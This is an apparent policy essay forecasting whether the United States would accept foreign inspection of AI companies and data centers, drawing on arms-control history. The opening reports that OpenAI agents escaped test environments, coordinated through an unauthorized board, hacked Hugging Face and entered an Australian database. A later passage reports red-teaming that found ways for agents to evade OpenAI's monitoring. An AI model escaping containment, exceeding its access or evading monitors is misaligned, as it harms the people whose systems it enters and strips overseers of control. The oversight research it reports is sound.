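Some of the governments pressing for oversight had a more direct complaint than other countries in the older cases. A UN scientific panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gotten into a government database of health statistics. Because an American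 company's product had already entered Australia's computers, its complaint does not depend on whether the United States is keeping a promise, as other countries' concerns under the CWC do.

Kratsios's objection also differs from Ambassador Mahley's in 2001. Mahley criticized a particular text after six years of negotiation, while Kratsios objected to global governance itself, before any text existed. His objection is closer to the sovereigntist position than almost anything the executive branch said about the BWC protocol.

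But the administration is also hostile to regulating AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump warned at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, published that month, quotes him as saying that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That position would be reason enough to oppose robust regulation by the United Nations, even without concerns about sovereignty.

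### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States on September 23, the day Kratsios spoke. By the end of the week, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Within three days, the administration had turned down a world body and made a deal with its main rival. This only weakly resembles the old pattern in arms control, because the deal with China does not allow inspections.

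ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. The White House said the two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and have "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's account uses "AI" throughout. Both accounts read like a political commitment.

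The channel depends on each government reporting on itself. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report must contain. If an American company did not tell Washington about an incident, Washington could not tell Beijing. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that hotline in 1963, 25 years before Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah, so a hotline can exist for a long time without leading to inspection.

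The talks have also grown out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during economic talks shortly before the summit, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American official speaking on the subject. The Treasury does not run weapons laboratories or escort foreign inspectors, so the agencies that fought over the BWC protocol may have had little reason to get involved yet.

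On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would show each government how the other tests models, but it would not let either government test the other's models or check that the tests had taken place.

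Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how a military command chooses targets, and neither country is likely to show that to the other.

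Bessent's other remarks fit the great-power explanation. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. That same week the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. A government that believes it can hold back a rival with export controls has less reason to bargain for inspections. The reported cyberattacks, however, give Washington a reason to want to know what Chinese developers are doing.

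The New York Times had also reported that American security services suspected that a businesswoman who had a relationship with Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. Even if the suspicion is wrong, it can't have made officials more comfortable with letting Chinese experts visit American AI companies.

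Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) gives the dates as December 14 and 15. The September ministers' meeting was the first in a series before the summit, so other countries have had three months to argue against the American request for no new institutions.

### Congress and federal inspectors

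Members of Congress have mostly argued about whether the American government should be able to inspect AI companies. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill that would have given the federal government access to AI models before their release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has made his own proposals on access.

Neither sovereignty nor fear of foreign spies can explain opposition to the blocked bill, because the officials who examined the models would have worked for the president, and courts and voters could have held them to account. The opposition looks like an effort to protect companies from their own government, as does the rule that kept two American agencies off OPCW visits. If a company's allies in Congress won't accept a federal inspector, they are unlikely to accept a foreign one, and they may give the inspector's nationality as the reason.

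Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed going much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. The government could hardly enforce such a ban without seeing what companies were training. But American officials would do the inspecting, and the bill has not become law.

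Fewer legislators have addressed agreements with other countries, and they have not asked for foreign inspectors. Seventeen Democratic senators signed a letter seeking an agreement with China, and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, has called for an AI treaty. Either could include foreign inspectors, but it could equally leave each country to police its own companies. A treaty would also need the votes of about four times as many senators, and some of the seventeen might oppose one that let Chinese officials into American data centers.

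Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in November, the news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected hearings and subpoenas, which committees can use to learn more about AI companies even if no bill passes. Cruz and his colleagues will be in the minority but will still have enough votes to sustain a filibuster.

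The new majorities will have much less power over foreign inspectors, since only the president can negotiate with China. They could ask the State Department in writing for the text of what Trump and Xi agreed, which would at least show whether the incident channel has written rules. They could also pass a law giving federal inspectors access to AI companies. Such a law might make a later treaty easier to carry out, since federal officials also escort foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

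### What company leaders have asked for

The leaders of two of the largest AI companies have asked for more international oversight than their government wants. According to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026), Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council on September 23 that corporate self-regulation was not enough and urged governments to act together on global standards. Anthropic had already proposed a global AI body, and Hallas says the call by some twenty countries echoed that proposal.

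The closest precedent for AI companies' support for global standards is chemical companies' support for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the chemical companies knew which inspection rules they were agreeing to. An AI company can sincerely want global standards without having decided whether to let foreign officials read its code. It may also like standards that its competitors would find harder to meet.

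AI companies also joined a voluntary accord in September 2026. It gives an inspector no right to enter if a company changes its mind.

### Whom the companies have let in

The access companies have allowed is better evidence than their statements about global bodies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto what METR reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

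The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners, and the bank can't send them home if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo began in London, so it is somewhat hard to classify as a domestic or foreign inspector, though it does not work for the British state.

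Outsiders with good access can find problems that a company has missed. Before the November agreements, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. In October METR described the results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

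Mahley had argued that visits to biological plants would reveal nothing useful. Two people did learn something useful at OpenAI in three weeks, but OpenAI wanted them to succeed. A host might want an inspector looking for a treaty violation to fail.

The British government already tests American models too, through the UK AI Security Institute. In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that both OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's help. It therefore learned how well an American product can attack a defended network, information that would interest any intelligence service.

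The British testing is the nearest thing to foreign inspection of an AI company so far, but it falls short of what a treaty would require. The testers examined how finished models behave, which does not require a visit to a data center or a copy of the weights. Britain is also one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so its access is weak evidence of how Washington would react to testers from China, or from an agency with Chinese staff.

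The table compares these arrangements with the CWC. The entries on ending access assume that a company can withdraw what it has offered voluntarily.

| Outsiders | Who has to consent | What the company can protect | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | It can require narrow redactions but can't veto reports | Either side |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor | It can redact confidential information and request delays | Either side |
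| UK AI Security Institute | The company and the British government | Whatever it chooses not to share | Either side |
| OPCW inspectors at an American chemical plant | The Senate for the treaty; the owner or a judge for the visit | Secrets covered by managed access | The American government, but not the company |

The AI companies have accepted closer scrutiny than most chemical plants receive, but they can still stop it, so other governments would have trouble relying on it. If an assessor left OpenAI after a dispute, China could not tell whether the company was hiding a violation or had fallen out with a contractor.

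### Who makes the old arguments now

Trump, Vance and Helberg are now the main people complaining that oversight burdens industry, while Altman and Amodei publicly ask for more of it. This doesn't fit well with the view that companies drive American refusals of inspection. But other AI companies may be less enthusiastic, and any company may tell officials something different in private, as drug companies may have done in 2001.

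The companies' contracts reflect worries about trade secrets. To protect those secrets, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved the right to redact reports, which is a form of managed access. Bessent has made the argument from American power. Trump made a version of it in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Kratsios's position is close to sovereigntism, without the constitutional detail. Nobody has proposed sending an inspector to a particular building, so there has been no reason to raise Yoo's questions about who appoints the inspectors or Pilon's about warrants. There has also been no text to criticize on Mahley's main ground, that inspections would not catch cheats.

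## Would the United States admit foreign inspectors to AI companies and data centers?

American AI companies already let some outsiders in, but only by invitation. An agreement to limit AI would need firmer access than that, and Washington's answer would depend on who the inspectors were and what they could see. There are four main possibilities, which could overlap:

- A world agency would make routine inspections of declared data centers and AI companies, and challenge inspections of other suspect sites.
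- Under reciprocal inspection, American and Chinese officials would visit sites in each other's countries.
- Under allied testing, institutes run by friendly governments would examine American models with the companies' consent.
- Under remote monitoring, chip tracking, sealed devices and cameras would do most of the work. The few foreigners who came to install or check the equipment would have American escorts.

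### What each kind of inspector would see

Inspectors would need to know whether a country's declared work follows the rules and whether it is also doing undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could answer both questions. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips. Sensors could measure a site's power use to estimate how much computing it has done, while trusted computers reran samples of the declared work to check the records. The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could begin those three with little preparation, but a country determined to cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers improve them.

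The most detailed plan for a world body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. They would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, which would probably mean looking at companies' code.

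Such low limits would require very thorough inspection. If each chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second, a data center with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Its monthly records would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time, or the unexplained time could include a forbidden run.

*Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out rules for challenge inspections. If a majority of the executive council approved an inspection, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would need the host's approval, and each host would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

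Some of these terms would conflict with American law. If Congress copied its 1998 chemical weapons law, a company could refuse entry until the government showed a judge probable cause, which would be hard to do in 24 hours. The United States might also be able to block inspections through the council. Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China as its only members, so a majority would require both votes, and either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

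*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, would make challenge inspections harder to block. A new organization would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. The trigger would be automatic because governments rarely accuse a country with powerful allies. Accepting it would be a much bigger concession than accepting other countries' right to request inspections, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. But an automatic trigger could make warrants easier to get, because a judge could examine the computing data, whereas a foreign government might keep its reasons for suspicion secret.

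Reciprocal inspections could begin with simpler checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could already visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could check these connections without reading any code.

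Chinese officials in an American data center would then see the number and arrangement of the chips, and perhaps the power supply and cooling. To check what a company had trained, they would need to rerun some of its work on computers that both countries trusted. Nobody has built such a facility for the two governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other American, Chinese and European researchers started to compare methods, but they concluded that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides would take more research and testing.

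Allied testers see only how a model behaves, and their access depends on the American government as well as the company. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office complains that the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June and could restrict access to other American models at any time without notice. A foreign institute's access could presumably end the same way.

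Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, hopes that cooperation among these institutes could grow into an international AI agency. Trial inspections of data centers would come in the last of five phases, after the institutes had tested models and agreed on safeguards. The early phases would be much easier for Washington to accept than the last, so progress on them would be weak evidence that inspections would follow.

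Remote monitoring, if it worked, would reveal the least to foreigners. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments cannot yet verify rules about the computing inside data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose devices in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have checked, where computers could analyze the results without revealing secrets.

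Some of this work has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips to check declared work by rerunning it. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a reason to be optimistic. The technology most needs hostile testing, and another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment and publish the results, including failures.

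### Where the explanations disagree

The six explanations for past American decisions make different predictions about these arrangements.

| Explanation | World agency | Reciprocal inspection with China | Allied testing | Remote monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereigntism | Refuse | Tolerate: it creates no authority above the two governments | Tolerate: the company can end it | Tolerate, unless a world body runs it |
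| Two-thirds rule | Refuse, or attach many conditions | Attach conditions | No prediction: the Senate does not vote | Accept, if it needs no treaty |
| Defense and industry pressure | Refuse, unless staying out would cost companies more | Refuse access to code, but perhaps allow chip counts | Accept: companies set the terms | Accept, if devices cannot reach model weights |
| Fear of spying | Refuse: some inspectors might be Chinese | Refuse | Accept testers from close intelligence partners | Accept, if Americans can take the devices apart |
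| Great-power position | Refuse, unless it is the only way into China | Accept, if China gives equal access | No clear prediction: little to gain or lose | Accept, if it shows enough of what China is doing |
| Public opinion | Accept | Uncertain: polls on monitoring with Russia are mixed | Accept, or not notice | Accept |

Public opinion is the only factor that clearly favors a world agency, and it has been a poor predictor of past decisions. A more useful test would be a proposal for an agency that could only read sealed meters, combined with trade restrictions on countries that did not join. Companies might then support inspection, as chemical companies did in 1997, but strict sovereigntists would still oppose it.

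The effect of trade restrictions on the United States would depend on what they restrict. Belfield would bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. That would put pressure on countries that buy chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them. Restrictions that threatened American AI companies' sales in Europe and Asia would give those companies more reason to lobby for inspection.

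If the great-power explanation is right, Washington would accept Chinese inspectors in return for access to China, but if it resists inspection because it fears spying, it would refuse them. The Soviet inspectors in Utah are evidence for the great-power view. But an inspector might be able to steal an AI model, which the Soviet inspectors could not have done with a missile.

Testing by allies is the least useful evidence for deciding between the explanations, because none of them clearly predicts that the United States would refuse it. If British testers are working at every American AI company by 2028, that will be weak evidence of how Washington would treat Chinese testers.

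Most of the explanations suggest that the United States would accept remote monitoring, but on conflicting conditions. Companies want a device at their own sites to reveal almost nothing, while American officials want the same kind of device in China to reveal a lot. The same device can't do both, so negotiators would have to find a measurement that reveals violations but little else. Chip counts and power use come closest, but they work only if the agreement limits computing power.

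### Estimates for 2030

For these estimates, "accepted" means that an arrangement is operating at an American site by the end of 2030, not merely signed. For the world agency and reciprocal inspection, foreign inspectors must have made at least one visit. Remote monitoring must be sending data from a commercial data center to another government or an international body. Allied institutes already test finished models, so they must meet a higher standard, with an allied government's staff working regularly inside at least two American AI companies.

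All the figures are judgments. The second column assumes no major AI disaster. The third assumes that one happens by the end of 2028, and that both governments blame it on AI and respond by seeking limits on their own developers.

| Arrangement | No major disaster | Disaster that moves both governments |
|---|---|---|
| World agency | Under 2% | 2–11% |
| Reciprocal inspection with China | 1–6% | 8–30% |
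| Remote monitoring | 3–14% | 16–49% |
| Allied testers inside companies | 29–65% | 36–77% |

Each of the first three arrangements requires four steps. The governments must start serious talks on verification, agree on terms that cover American sites, get whatever they need from Congress, and have the system working in time. Each percentage in the next table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying across a row gives the central estimate.

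| Arrangement and condition | Serious talks | Agreed terms | Congress | Working by end of 2030 | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World agency, no disaster | 10% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 0.3% |
| World agency, disaster | 50% | 35% | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Reciprocal inspection, no disaster | 25% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 2% |
| Reciprocal inspection, disaster | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% | 16% |
| Remote monitoring, no disaster | 35% | 45% | 70% | 60% | 7% |
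| Remote monitoring, disaster | 80% | 65% | 80% | 70% | 29% |

Each range comes from lowering and raising the estimate for every step in the row by ten percentage points. For reciprocal inspection after a disaster, the range is 8 to 30 percent. Small disagreements about each step therefore produce a large difference in the result.

Serious talks about inspection seem unlikely without a disaster, because the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI and its agreements with China so far involve no inspectors. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have less than two years to change this. The talks with China could expand, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and each side's intentions could easily derail them.

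A disaster would make talks much more likely. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks, which led rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly. But when mailed anthrax killed five Americans in the fall of 2001, a few months after Washington rejected the BWC protocol, the United States did not return to the protocol. The estimates assume a disaster that makes both governments want limits, but the governments might still disagree about inspections.

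The estimates for agreed terms follow the past record most closely. The United States accepted all three bilateral agreements but only two of the six multilateral ones, which would suggest a chance of reciprocal inspection higher than 30 or 45 percent. The estimates are lower because the United States has more leading AI companies than China does, and so more to expose, and because inspectors could easily carry away much of what they learned. The estimate for remote monitoring is higher because limits on access have helped win American consent before.

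Congress matters less for remote monitoring, since companies could volunteer to host the devices. Visits to unwilling companies would need a law, and an Article II treaty would also need the votes of 67 senators. The Senate has approved inspection by a world body twice, so the figures for the world agency at this step are not tiny. But those figures apply only to a text that the president already supports, and such a text would probably let the president turn inspectors away.

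Timing hurts the world agency most. Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah seven months after the INF Treaty was signed. The United States took more than five years after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass the law implementing it, and the Additional Protocol took more than ten years to enter into force. An AI agency that took as long as either of the last two would not be ready by 2030, even if governments signed the agreement tomorrow.

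The estimate for allied testing depends on different steps. Without a disaster, it assumes a 70 percent chance that two companies offer the access, a 75 percent chance that Washington permits it, and an 85 percent chance that the testers are working there by 2030, which multiply to about 45 percent. After a disaster, the first figure rises to 80 percent and the last to 90 percent, giving 54 percent. The chance that Washington permits the access stays at 75 percent because a frightened government might either welcome its allies' help or deny all outsiders access to the models.

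Washington seems comfortable working with small groups of friendly governments. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that the United States agreed with eight partners in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The administration also accepts some outside checks at home. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that its September accord with AI companies included voluntary independent audits.

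### Signs that should change the estimates

- AI companies ask for a particular kind of inspection. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Sam Altman discussed such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed shared safety standards. A request that named the inspectors and what they could see would be much stronger evidence of support for inspection.
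- Foreign officials make a trial visit. A Chinese visit to a commercial data center would be the most important, but even a visit to an Energy Department supercomputer would help, as the 1988 visit to Nevada did for nuclear testing. The American government held only two trial inspections for the BWC, so a series of them would be a clear change.
- Congress considers a bill with warrants for foreign inspections. The bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require independent verification of the most powerful models, according to an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. It deals with American verifiers. Supporters could later add rules for escorting foreign officials, and that addition would be the sign to watch for.
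- China offers equal access. If it offered to open every data center above a certain size, the chance of agreeing on terms might double from 30 to 60 percent, which would also double the estimate for reciprocal inspection without a disaster. Washington's reply would matter as much as the offer, as it did in 1987, when Moscow's willingness made Washington more cautious.
- The Pentagon puts secret computers in the same data center as commercial ones. This should lower every estimate except the one for allied testing, because officials would want to keep foreigners out of the whole site. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites for this reason.

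A trial visit would be a stronger sign than a published letter or proposal. Companies and researchers can publish those with little effort, but a visit would force agencies and companies to decide what they were willing to show.

### How the forecast could fail

Most past inspections took place at sites that belonged to the government or depended on its contracts, but AI data centers are mostly private. The estimates could therefore be too high, because the companies might sue to block inspections, or too low, because companies can invite inspectors without Senate approval. If several large customers or insurers demanded foreign inspections, they might go ahead as long as the government didn't block them.

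The government could also take over the leading AI projects. The president would then have more legal power to admit inspectors, as at the nuclear test site in 1988, but the work would probably become secret. Reciprocal inspection would look more like nuclear arms control, with two governments trading access to their own sites, and the companies' views would matter much less.

AI is also changing faster than weapons did, so an agreement could be out of date before Congress passed the law to implement it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still mostly work, whereas AI systems change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers could use better algorithms, or spread training across many sites, to break the rules with smaller groups of chips that are harder for inspectors to find.

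Speed could also help inspection. If officials in both countries came to believe that a dangerous system was months away, they might agree within weeks to inspections that would normally take years to negotiate. Alarming test results at an American company and a Chinese one might be enough to convince them, even without a disaster. In that case, the estimates that assume no disaster would be too low.

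The inspectorate might also struggle to recruit skilled inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the agency could not compete with those salaries, companies could easily mislead its inspectors, and the United States might reject inspections for the reason it gave in 2001, that they would find nothing useful.

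AI companies' secrets may turn out to be easier or harder to protect than the estimates assume. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both countries could examine a model, report only whether it broke the rules, and then delete everything else it learned, which no human inspector can do. That would remove much of the objection to letting a rival examine code, and make reciprocal inspection and a world agency more likely. But each country would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the system, and AI developers cannot yet prove that even about their own models.
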